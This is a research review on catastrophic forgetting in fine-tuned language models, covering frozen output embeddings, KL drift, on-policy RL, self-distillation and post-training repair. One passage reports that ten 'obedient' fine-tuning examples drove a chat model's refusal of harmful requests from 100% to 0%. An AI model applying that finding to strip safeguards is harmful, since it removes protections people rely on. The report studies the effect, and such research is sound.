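LoRA forgot 81% less than full fine-tuning at the higher rate, but only 12% less at the lower one, where full fine-tuning also learned considerably more. Much of LoRA's protection came from leaving the output layer frozen, as it does by default (last row). The low rank also helped, since in TinyLlama-1.1B, another model, freezing the output layer without LoRA at this very high rate led to 5.13 nats of forgetting, compared with 0.06 with LoRA.

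### Freezing one group of weights at a time

Measuring how far each weight moves doesn't show which movements cause forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* tests for the cause by freezing one group of weights during training and checking how much less the model forgets. In most of the experiments, the models were trained on Korean. Among the freezes that didn't impair learning, freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting the most.

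Each token has a row of weights, called its output embedding, that produces its score. A token that never appears in the new text always has a target probability of zero, so every update pushes its score down. When a model trains on Korean, for example, the scores of English words that don't appear in the text keep falling.

The push is tiny because the model already gives the word a low probability in Korean text. But Adam rescales each weight's update by the usual size of its gradient:

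step = learning rate × m / ( √v + ε )

Here m is the recent average of the gradient, v is the recent average of its square, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient is always 10⁻⁷, its step is 10⁻⁷ / (1.1 × 10⁻⁷), or 91%, of the learning rate. A steady gradient a thousand times larger would produce only a slightly larger step.

The table shows how much forgetting fell when the researchers froze the output embeddings with the smallest gradients, or the same number of weights elsewhere. The last column shows how freezing the output embeddings affected learning Korean.

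| Model | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Other layers | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31% | 3% | 11% | +5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34% | −1% | 0% | +2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31% | −1% | 4% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% | shared with output | 12% | +4% |
| Pythia-160M | −6% | 10% | 29% | −13% |

Freezing the output embeddings failed in Pythia-160M, the smallest model, because the learning rate was too high, not because the model was small. At the rate that had seemed best for learning Korean, the model's loss on old text rose by more than 3 nats, and freezing made this slightly worse. At a thirtieth of that rate, freezing removed 69% of the forgetting, and learning improved by 3%.

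A developer can get a similar effect by raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone. The weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁷ then takes only 0.1% of a full step. This change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters, with no clear loss of learning.

The explanation applies mainly when the new text lacks much of the old vocabulary. In two Pythia models fine-tuned on English instructions, freezing the whole output layer reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the other weights, reduced forgetting by 28% to 40% but also reduced learning by 4% to 6%. The new task needed the same weights that the old tasks depended on, so no freeze could separate them cleanly.

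*A Deafening Silence* doesn't test distillation, but distillation could weaken this kind of forgetting if the student is trained to match the teacher's full probabilities. The target for an absent token is then the teacher's small probability instead of zero, so training stops lowering the token's probability once it matches the teacher's. A student trained only on the teacher's text would not have this protection.

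### Averaging old and new weights

A developer can also fine-tune without constraints and then move all the weights part of the way back to their original values. If forgetting grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, as in the EWC formula, moving them halfway back should remove 75% of it. *A Deafening Silence* tests this on Qwen2.5-0.5B after training on Korean with 1% replay.

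| Distance moved back | Predicted reduction in forgetting | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% | 22% |
| 20% | 36% | 41% |
| 30% | 51% | 57% |
| 50% | 75% | 81% |

The square law works well in this test, but Su and Zhang's linear model, a different local approximation, couldn't predict when a model would forget individual facts. One likely reason for the difference is that the square law's test averages over a large amount of text, which can hide sudden changes in particular answers.

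Moving the weights back 5% lost 1% of the learning, and moving them back 50% lost 30%. Averaging therefore makes it easy to choose a compromise after training, but it can't match a method that avoids the damage without losing any learning. Undoing the drift in the output embeddings alone reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, apparently because those embeddings had also changed in ways that compensated for it.

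## Drift of outputs as the cause, and on-policy training as the remedy

Constraining the weights protects old tasks only indirectly, because two models with quite different weights can give the same answers. A newer explanation is that the further fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs on the new task, the more the model forgets. If so, the remedy is to train on text close to what the model already writes, and the closest is text it generates itself.

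### Predicting forgetting from the new task

*RL's Razor* gives the most precise version of this claim. It measures drift as:

drift = average, over new-task prompts x, of KL( old(· | x) || new(· | x) )

Here "old" is the model before fine-tuning and "new" is the model after it. The measure needs no old data, so a developer could track it during training without knowing which old tasks to protect.

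The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (calling software correctly), trying dozens of settings each for SFT and RL. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six benchmarks of existing abilities. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no change in the benchmark scores. With SFT, the model lost existing abilities on all three tasks, most sharply in mathematics. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so SFT on those two tasks was also distillation in its simplest form.

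RL on language models takes too much compute for the number of runs needed to compare possible predictors, so the researchers also built a small image network. They first trained it jointly to recognise items of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so that 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 6. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", and another used two labels for each parity.

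They used about 500 checkpoints per method to fit a curve relating forgetting to each possible predictor, then calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² in the image network |
|---|---|
| KL on the new task, old model first | 0.96 |
| KL on the new task, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
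| Change in hidden activations | 0.55 |
| Unweighted weight change | 0.34 |

The SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve, so the amount of drift predicted forgetting regardless of the training method. The weighted change in weights, which is essentially the EWC penalty, was a much worse predictor, perhaps because EWC's local approximation becomes inaccurate over a whole training run. In the language models, drift predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, and the researchers attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

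Chen and colleagues also compared SFT with RL in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, they trained only on correct answers from a 70B Llama model. The table shows results for the two larger models, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop on old tasks | RL gain | RL drop on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
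| Llama 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models trained with RL on the number puzzles learned more than those trained with SFT and forgot less. RL models trained on instruction following also forgot less, but this may be partly because they learned less.

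Chen and colleagues checked the KL predictor on their two smaller models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting. The correlation is weak largely because it pools the three tasks. RL on the number puzzles produced a KL of 71 in the 1B Llama model without any forgetting, while one kind of SFT on exam questions produced a KL of 3 in the 1.5B Qwen model and caused 14 points of forgetting. The puzzles gave much larger KL values under every method, probably because their answers are longer. Within each task, the published figures give correlations of 0.75 to 0.90, although each rests on only six trained models and mostly reflects the gap between RL and SFT. Between two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL did not reliably cause more forgetting. The predictor therefore seems useful for comparing runs on one task, but a given KL value doesn't correspond to a fixed amount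 of forgetting.

Drift on the new task can't be the whole cause either. A model trained with replay can learn the new task just as well and forget far less, even though its answers on the new task presumably shift about as much. *RL's Razor* doesn't explain how a shift on the new task damages performance on old ones, but it shows that in the image network, the updates that shifted the digit outputs most also tended to point in directions that worsened performance on clothing.

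### SFT on the closest correct labels

If drift causes forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels are close to the model's own outputs. This was easy to test on the image network because it has only ten possible answers. For each image, the researchers calculated the distribution over correct digits that was closest to the original network's output, then drew the SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did.

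In a second test, they trained a network by SFT on the outputs of one that had been through RL. This student matched its teacher's trade-off between the two tasks. Off-policy training therefore need not cause much forgetting if the training data comes from the right source, which is encouraging for distillation. However, both tests used only the image network, and a language model has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate the closest correct distribution directly.

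### Why RL stays close to the original model

Suppose the original model gives one correct answer with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.2, and wrong answers the rest of the time. A fine-tuned model could become perfectly accurate in several ways:

| Fine-tuned model | First correct answer | Second correct answer | KL(new \|\| old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweights both | 0.71 | 0.29 | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 |
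| Always gives the first | 1 | 0 | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 |
| Always gives the second | 0 | 1 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |

Reweighting means discarding the wrong answers and scaling up the correct ones in proportion. It always gives the smallest possible KL(new || old). To see why, let S be the set of correct answers and P(S) their total probability under the old model. For any new model that gives only correct answers:

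KL( new || old ) = KL( new || old restricted to S ) − ln P(S)

The second term is the same for every such model. The first term is zero only if the new model keeps the old proportions, here 5 to 2.

The predictor in *RL's Razor* uses the opposite direction, KL(old || new). That divergence is infinite if the new model gives no probability to the old model's wrong answers, but real models always give them some. If the wrong answers keep a total probability of 0.01, a model that reweights both correct answers is again much closer to the original. Its KL(old || new) is 0.78, compared with 2.66 for a model that gives 0.98 to the second correct answer and 0.01 to the first.

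RL tends to reweight the model's existing answers because it learns from answers the model samples. If the model gives one correct answer more often than another, the more frequent answer gets more of the reinforcement. *RL's Razor* includes a proof that repeated reweighting leads to the fully accurate model closest to the original, but the proof's conditions don't generally hold for neural networks.

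Actual gradient steps also don't preserve the proportions exactly. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, the expected update to each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. That is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15 for the first correct answer and 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06 for the second, so the first answer's probability grows relative to the second's. Even if the model ended up giving only the first answer, it would have moved just 0.69 nats, though it would have lost variety, which a later section covers. SFT can move the model much further. If a teacher's answer had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the old model, learning to always give it would move the model 6.9 nats.

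RL also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong answers, so the researchers tested this separately on the chemistry questions. They compared four methods:

| | Also trains on wrong answers | Trains only on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | Standard RL | RL with zero weight on wrong answers |
| **Off-policy** | SimPO, which contrasts correct and wrong answers | SFT |

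Models trained with either on-policy method forgot little, and less than those trained with either off-policy method. Chen and colleagues ruled out two other features of RL as explanations. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm, which omits the usual comparison between sampled answers, learned less but generally forgot about as little.

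Earlier work had suggested that RL protects old abilities by changing only a small share of the weights. *RL's Razor* traces this sparsity to a 16-bit number format, which rounded many of RL's small updates to zero. Training in 32-bit format removed the sparsity without changing performance.

### The two KL divergences and forgetting

RL's resistance to forgetting is surprising, because SFT minimises the mode-covering forward KL, while RL with a KL penalty minimises the mode-seeking reverse KL. The link between RL and reverse KL comes from rewriting the RL objective:

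average reward − β × KL( new || old ) = −β × KL( new || target ) + constant

target(y) ∝ old(y) × exp( reward(y)/β )

With rewards of 0 and 1, the target multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the two correct answers in the earlier example would keep their 5 to 2 ratio.

Chen and colleagues studied the apparent contradiction with a toy model whose output is a single number. The ideal output distribution has two bell curves. One is centered around −3, holds 75% of the probability and represents old knowledge, and the other is centered around 3.5, holds 25% and represents the new task. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the model's distribution overlapped with each curve.

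In the first version, the model was a single bell curve that began near the old task's curve and had to move or stretch to learn the new task. When its overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, the model had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. It forgot slightly less under forward KL, which fits the description of forward KL as "mode-covering".

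In the second version, the model had two bell curves, one near the old knowledge and a spare one around 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other largely intact. Forward KL trained only on samples from the new task, so it also moved probability out of the old curve, and the overlap there fell by 0.12. A lower learning rate reduced this drop, but the model then failed to learn the new task.

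Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the second version, since they can already produce many kinds of answer. The toy model supports their argument only when one of those kinds is fairly close to what the new task requires. When they started the spare curve further away, training with reverse KL caused forgetting too. Like the toy model in the section on replay, this one has no prompts.

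### Fresh answers and stored answers

On-policy training is slow because the model has to generate new answers at every step. A faster option is to generate answers once, before training begins, and use the correct ones for SFT. Chen and colleagues tried this with up to five answers per prompt, but it didn't prevent forgetting. On exam questions, the 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points on old tasks with this method, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the 70B model's answers and 0.3 after RL.

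A likely reason is that the stored answers stop being representative of the model once training starts. SFT keeps raising their probability, however likely they have become. If the only stored answer to a prompt is the second one in the earlier example, enough training will push the model towards always giving it, which would be a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the original model. Fresh samples would still include the first answer.

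Developers can get most of on-policy training's protection against forgetting without generating text at every step. When Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters generated new answers only at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers. SFT on answers saved during an RL run also worked well, with slightly less gain and slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

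### Datasets at different distances from the model

Chen and colleagues varied who wrote the answers and when. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 23 public datasets, one at a time, using 2.5 million tokens of answers from each. Eighteen datasets contained mathematics, and the other five contained code, science or general instructions. They measured drift as KL(new || old), the opposite direction to the one used in *RL's Razor*, and forgetting as the average fall in score on five tests of science, general knowledge and coding.

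Datasets that caused more drift also caused more forgetting, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between drift and the change in the old scores. Every dataset was the same size, so longer training alone doesn't explain the result. But the datasets differed in many ways besides their distance from the model. For example, some contained code, and two of the five tests measured coding ability.

A second experiment removed many of these differences. Koh and colleagues took one mathematics dataset and prepared three sets of answers to its prompts, each with 2 million tokens:

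- **High shift:** DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning followed by its solution.
- **Medium shift:** only DeepSeek-R1's final solution.
- **Low shift:** correct solutions written by the model itself before training.

The smaller the shift, the better the model did at both mathematics and coding afterwards. The low-shift answers improved its mathematics and preserved its coding. This is better evidence that drift causes forgetting than the comparison of 23 datasets, although the three versions differ in style. Only the first version contains long reasoning, so teaching the model to write at length could cause some of the damage.

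The result seems inconsistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that a model's own stored answers aren't enough. The amount of training may explain the difference. Koh and colleagues made one pass through the data with LoRA, while Chen and colleagues made two, giving their models more opportunity to memorise particular answers. Even when a dataset is initially close to a model's own outputs, training on it for long enough can move the model far from where it started.

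### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Sampling correct answers from the model works only if it can already solve some of the problems, and RL also needs a reward. Developers often have neither, only example answers written by someone else. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use such examples on-policy. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses one model as both teacher and student:

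1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same question together with the example answer, and an instruction to respond in its own words.
3. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student never has the example in its prompt, so it has to learn to answer without it. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher couldn't benefit from what the student had learned, and a teacher with the student's current weights made training unstable.

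The method is equivalent to RL with a reward that comes from the model itself:

reward(token) = ln teacher(token | question, example) − ln student(token | question)

If the example raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for that token is ln 3, or 1.10. The derivation uses reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with forward KL at each token of the student's answer.

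The method reduces forgetting only if the teacher is both accurate and close to the original model. Adding the example to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on tool use from 42% to 100%. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the same examples.

The table shows the results after training on each of three tasks. In each cell, the first number is the percentage score on the new task and the second is the average over six old benchmarks.

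| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more and forgot less in all three cases. It still caused some forgetting that the averages don't show. After chemistry training, instruction following fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with self-distillation, compared with 35.3% with SFT. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on the three tasks in sequence, self-distillation preserved each skill while the model learned the next, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next task.

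They also tested whether a good teacher is enough by itself by training the student on the teacher's answers. This improved tool use more than ordinary SFT did, but less than training on the student's own answers. The comparison covered only the new task, so it doesn't show how much on-policy text contributed to the reduced forgetting.

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. Students can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher that has a text in its prompt. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly fixed this. A larger limitation is that the method worked poorly for turning an ordinary model into one that writes out long reasoning, since that requires a large change in its usual outputs.

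### Why self-distillation might preserve old skills

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theory of how the example affects training. They treat reasoning as a path through a network of steps. Most steps are routine, such as rearranging an equation, and a few are the key ideas that a problem requires. In their model, the example changes the teacher's probabilities only at the key steps. The teacher and student agree on the routine steps, so training doesn't change them. SFT trains on every step of the example and can overwrite the routine steps of an old task where they differ from the example's.

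They prove that SFT drives the probability of conflicting old paths towards zero, while self-distillation keeps the old task's success rate high. The second result depends heavily on the assumption that related tasks never need different key steps from the same point. Under that assumption, conflicts can arise only at routine steps, which self-distillation doesn't change. The theory also implies that self-distillation leaves mistakes in the routine steps uncorrected, whereas SFT can fix them.

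In a small test, Uemura and Suzuki trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then probability. The model kept its algebra skills with self-distillation but lost much of them with SFT. But they designed each hint to change the teacher's output at only one mistaken step, and limited the size of the change. The test therefore supports the idea that localised updates reduce forgetting, but doesn't show that ordinary example answers produce such updates.

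### When the new task requires a large shift

Self-distillation did less well in an independent test. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with SFT and with the paper's own variant. In that variant, the teacher still has the example in its prompt, but both models are run on the example's tokens instead of an answer from the student. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with the new-task score first and the average over old benchmarks second.

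| Training | Tool use | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 / 66.0 | 0.3 / 66.0 |
| SFT | 66.0 / 64.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 |
| Self-distillation | 35.1 / 66.0 | 5.8 / 65.1 |
| Variant using the example's tokens | 67.0 / 64.8 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

Self-distillation preserved the old abilities almost perfectly, but the model got worse at tool use and learned hardly any news. Because it learned so little, its high scores on the old abilities are weak evidence that the method protects against forgetting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when a model knows nothing about a subject, its own answers are mostly wrong, and the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide once an answer has started wrong.

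Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite for new facts. Their 7B model reached 89% on questions about natural disasters in 2025 with self-distillation and 80% with SFT. The teacher's prompt may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher both the relevant article and the answer, and accuracy fell to 75% with the article alone and lower still with the answer alone. Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher only the correct response. They also used the same learning rate for every method, while Shenfeld and colleagues searched for the best settings for each. Self-distillation also requires a model that can make good use of an example in its prompt, which is a problem for small models, as a later section discusses.

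In tests of Zhu's variant on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SFT greatly changed the model's predictions even where the example was only one of several good options. These were positions in the tool-use examples where the teacher spread its probability over several next tokens, often because a synonym would have done equally well. The original model gave its own five most likely tokens a total probability of 0.88 at these positions. SFT cut the total for those tokens to 0.05, and the variant cut it to 0.10. The variant is still off-policy, and it caused only slightly less forgetting than SFT in most tests, so softer targets recovered only a small part of the protection that on-policy training provides.

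Learning new facts may require a large shift from the original model, whatever the training method. By the formula above, a model that always answers correctly must move at least −ln P(S) from the original. That is 0.36 nats if the original gave the correct answer 70% of the time, but 13.8 nats if it did so one time in a million. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for drift to SFT on recent news, a weak penalty changed little and a stronger one substantially reduced what the model learned. Staying close to the original is most useful when the model can already produce a good answer and only needs to do so more often.

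## Suppression instead of erasure

A model that fails a test after fine-tuning may still have the ability the test measures. Fine-tuning may have suppressed it by changing which abilities the model uses, while leaving the weights that support it mostly intact. If so, a developer might restore the ability with little compute, without replaying everything the model once learned. Models with little spare capacity do overwrite old knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the loss is suppression and how long suppression stays reversible.

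### Recovery with a new prompt or a few examples

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that a different prompt can restore capabilities a language model seems to have lost, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on old tasks by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning or by adding a meaningless suffix to the instructions. The suffix is better evidence of suppression, because part of a correct solution can give away some of the answer.

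Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it obedient, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the share back to about 99%. The recovery is weak evidence that the old safety training had survived, because the ten refusals may have taught the model to refuse everything.

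Their experiment with invented biographies is much more convincing:

1. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and universities.
2. They trained it to answer questions about those people.
3. They trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.
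4. They took checkpoints from throughout this training, retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half.

After the retraining, accuracy was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 updates and 96% for the final one. The retraining can't have supplied the answers, because one invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question.

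They trace this loss mainly to the lowest layers, and freezing those layers during step 3 raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Replaying a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%. Replaying generated examples reached only 19%, because fewer than a fifth of them were valid, distinct and factually correct. Freezing didn't help the Qwen model trained on Korean, so it isn't a general solution.

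### Old facts that return without help

Palit and colleagues found that a model can recover old facts without any repair. They split the possible answers to each question, such as cities, into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. After training a model on both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning text never mentioned group A, so the recovered facts must have stayed in the weights.

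Questions about different people look alike, so their internal representations have a lot in common. In a simplified model of memory, Palit and colleagues show that early training therefore moves every old representation in the same direction:

change in an old fact's representation ≈ −α × average error signal from the new facts

Here α measures how much the questions have in common. Since all the new answers come from B's half, the shared shift raises the scores of B's answers for everyone. Suppose that for a person in group A, the model gives Lima a score of 8, Oslo 5, and Cairo, which is from B's half, 2. If the shift adds 7 to B's answers, Cairo has the highest score, 9. But Lima still scores higher than Oslo, and subtracting 7 from Cairo's score restores the right answer.

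They tested this in a transformer by subtracting, for each attribute, the average change in scores from every old fact. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They attribute the natural recovery to normalisation, which fixes the size of each representation, so a large shared shift shrinks the part specific to each person. This helps while the parts specific to the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new people's facts, the shift interferes with correct answers, and training reverses it.

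OLMo-2-1B showed the same collapse, recovery and decline when it learned random facts about invented people. But when it learned the manufacturers of real products, its recall of the old facts didn't recover. A car's name hints at a carmaker, so the shared shift presumably stayed useful.

They then edited the weights. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple changes, called singular components, which can be ranked by size. Removing the largest component from each matrix's update restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random change of the same size made no difference. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version that recalled the new facts equally well.

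### An artificial grammar with deleted rules

Facts are easy to test because each has one right answer. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied a more general skill, the use of grammar. In their artificial language, a rule replaces one of 24 symbols with a pair of symbols, and further rules replace each of those in turn, producing a sequence of 16 tokens after four levels. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable rules at every level. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so software can work out which rules produced any valid sequence.

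They trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar for a million updates. Then they deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training for up to ten million updates on text that used only the remaining rules, so the model had no new rules to learn.

To measure use of the deleted rules, they had the model generate 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint and counted how often those rules appeared. To measure the internal representation, they took a sequence x, replaced one of its rules with a deleted rule for the same symbol to get x′, and compared the model's hidden states h, each a standardised list of d numbers:

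similarity = average of (1/d) · h(x) · h(x′)

A value near 1 means the model still treats the two rules as equivalent. Similarly, a model that has stopped writing "couch" might still treat "couch" in a prompt as another word for "sofa".

The deleted rules quickly fell from half of all the rules the model used to almost none. The similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more updates. In the meantime, the model could still interpret deleted rules in its prompt and predict what came next. A classifier trained only to identify symbols from the kept rules also worked on the deleted ones, a connection it couldn't have learned by itself.

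### Why suppression is fast and erosion slow

Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute suppression to a steady push from the training data and erosion to random noise in the updates. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every update. Steady pushes add up, while random ones mostly cancel, so after t updates a weight has moved about η·t in the first case and η·√t in the second. The number of updates needed to move a distance D is therefore:

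steady push: t ≈ D/η

random noise: t ≈ (D/η)²

With a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should take 10 times as many updates and erosion 100 times as many. Experiments at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten closely matched both predictions. This is another reason lower learning rates reduce forgetting. A developer who cuts the rate to a tenth and trains for ten times as long gets the same steady movement, but only a tenth of the progress towards erosion.

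To test whether the representations erode because training keeps pushing the deleted rules down, one experiment removed wrong tokens from the loss once their scores were more than 8 nats below the top score. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations eroded on the same schedule as before.

Strong enough weight decay sped up erosion. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and so away from their pretrained values, over about 1/(η·λ) updates, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 updates. A pull towards the original weights delayed erosion, and a strong pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor this pull changed how fast the model stopped using the deleted rules, because the weights had to move only slightly for that to happen. Testing only the model's outputs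 would therefore have missed most of what the pull towards the original weights protected.

Palit and colleagues explain slow erosion differently. In their experiments, the model's answer for each old fact drifts towards the answers for the new facts it most resembles. Both accounts may be right, because the restricted grammar contained nothing new that could displace the old rules in this way.

### English and French

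Luo, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model trained on documents that switched randomly between English and French. When they continued training on English alone, the model stopped writing French well before 100 updates. To test whether it still understood French, they compared its representations of real sentences with those of the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, taking greater similarity as a sign of lost understanding. The similarity rose only after about 100 updates. Checkpoints from before that point that had stopped writing French recovered the ability immediately when trained on both languages again, while later checkpoints relearned it much more slowly. The researchers found similar results with English and Turkish.

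The delay was short in practical terms. Each update used about 33,000 tokens, so 100 updates used about 3.3 million, fewer than many fine-tuning datasets contain. A larger model or a lower learning rate might extend the delay, but there is little evidence from larger models. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to prefer certain code formatting, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

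### Repair after training

If suppression explains much of the loss, developers should be able to repair a model after fine-tuning. Three methods from 2026 report high recovery at low cost:

| Method | Old abilities | New task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral editing | 80.9% of the damage repaired | 97.3% of the tuned model's score | Minutes on one GPU |
| HyperRepair | 93.4% of the original model's score | 99.5% of the tuned model's score | Under a minute per model, after training the repair system |
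| Tuned answer as context | 94.2% of the gap recovered | 92.0% of the gains kept | Two models answer every query |

The percentages aren't comparable, because a high percentage of a score is easier to keep than the same percentage of a gain or loss. Before repair, the models in the HyperRepair test already scored about 82% as high as the original models. Based on the published scores, the method recovered roughly 62% of the average loss.

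**Spectral editing.** In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) split the change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix into singular components. They keep the large components, which they assume carry the new task, and discard the rest as noise. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value. They tested the method on 14 fine-tuned models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. In the worst case, training on medical questions had cut a model's score on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the edit recovered 88% of that loss.

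However, averaging the old and new weights repaired 76.3% of the damage across all the models, almost as much as the spectral edit. Spectral editing had a clearer advantage on other tasks that fine-tuning had improved, where it preserved 73% of the gains, compared with 56% for averaging.

It's also odd that this edit keeps the largest components, when Palit and colleagues recovered old facts by removing the largest one. Perhaps the largest component carries the early shared shift and the small ones carry accumulated noise, so each edit repairs a different kind of damage. Applying both edits to the same model at several stages of training would test this.

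In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attach a small network that corrects the model's final hidden states. A gate turns the correction off for prompts from the new task. They train these repairs for nine fine-tuned models, then train another network to generate a repair for a new fine-tuned model. This network's input is the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on 150 general prompts. The repair adds only about 0.13% to the number of parameters.

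**Tuned answer as context.** In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) give the original model the question and the tuned model's answer, and ask it to treat that answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. Across eight pairs of models, accuracy on competition mathematics was 11.3% for the originals, 56.0% for the tuned models and 53.8% for the combination. On a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 71.3%, 52.7% and 69.8%. The method needs no access to weights, but a developer has to keep and run both models, which is a drawback when a small model is meant to save money.

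### Whether recovery proves that the ability survived

A repair can restore an ability by supplying the missing information from another source. This happens when the original model receives the tuned model's answer as context, because the intact original model writes the final answer. Tang, Hua and colleagues also gave tuned models their own answers as context, with the same instructions. In the nutrition test, these models recognised only 17.9% of the prompts that weren't about food, compared with 98.0% when the original model wrote the final answer. The method is useful, but it doesn't show what the tuned model still stores.

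HyperRepair learns from labelled examples of the abilities it later restores. After fine-tuning on legal contracts, one Qwen2.5-7B model scored 53.8% on a set of science questions, up from the original model's 51.4%. The repair raised this to 65.4%. Fine-tuning had not lowered the score, so the repair must have added something, and it could equally have retaught abilities that a model had forgotten.

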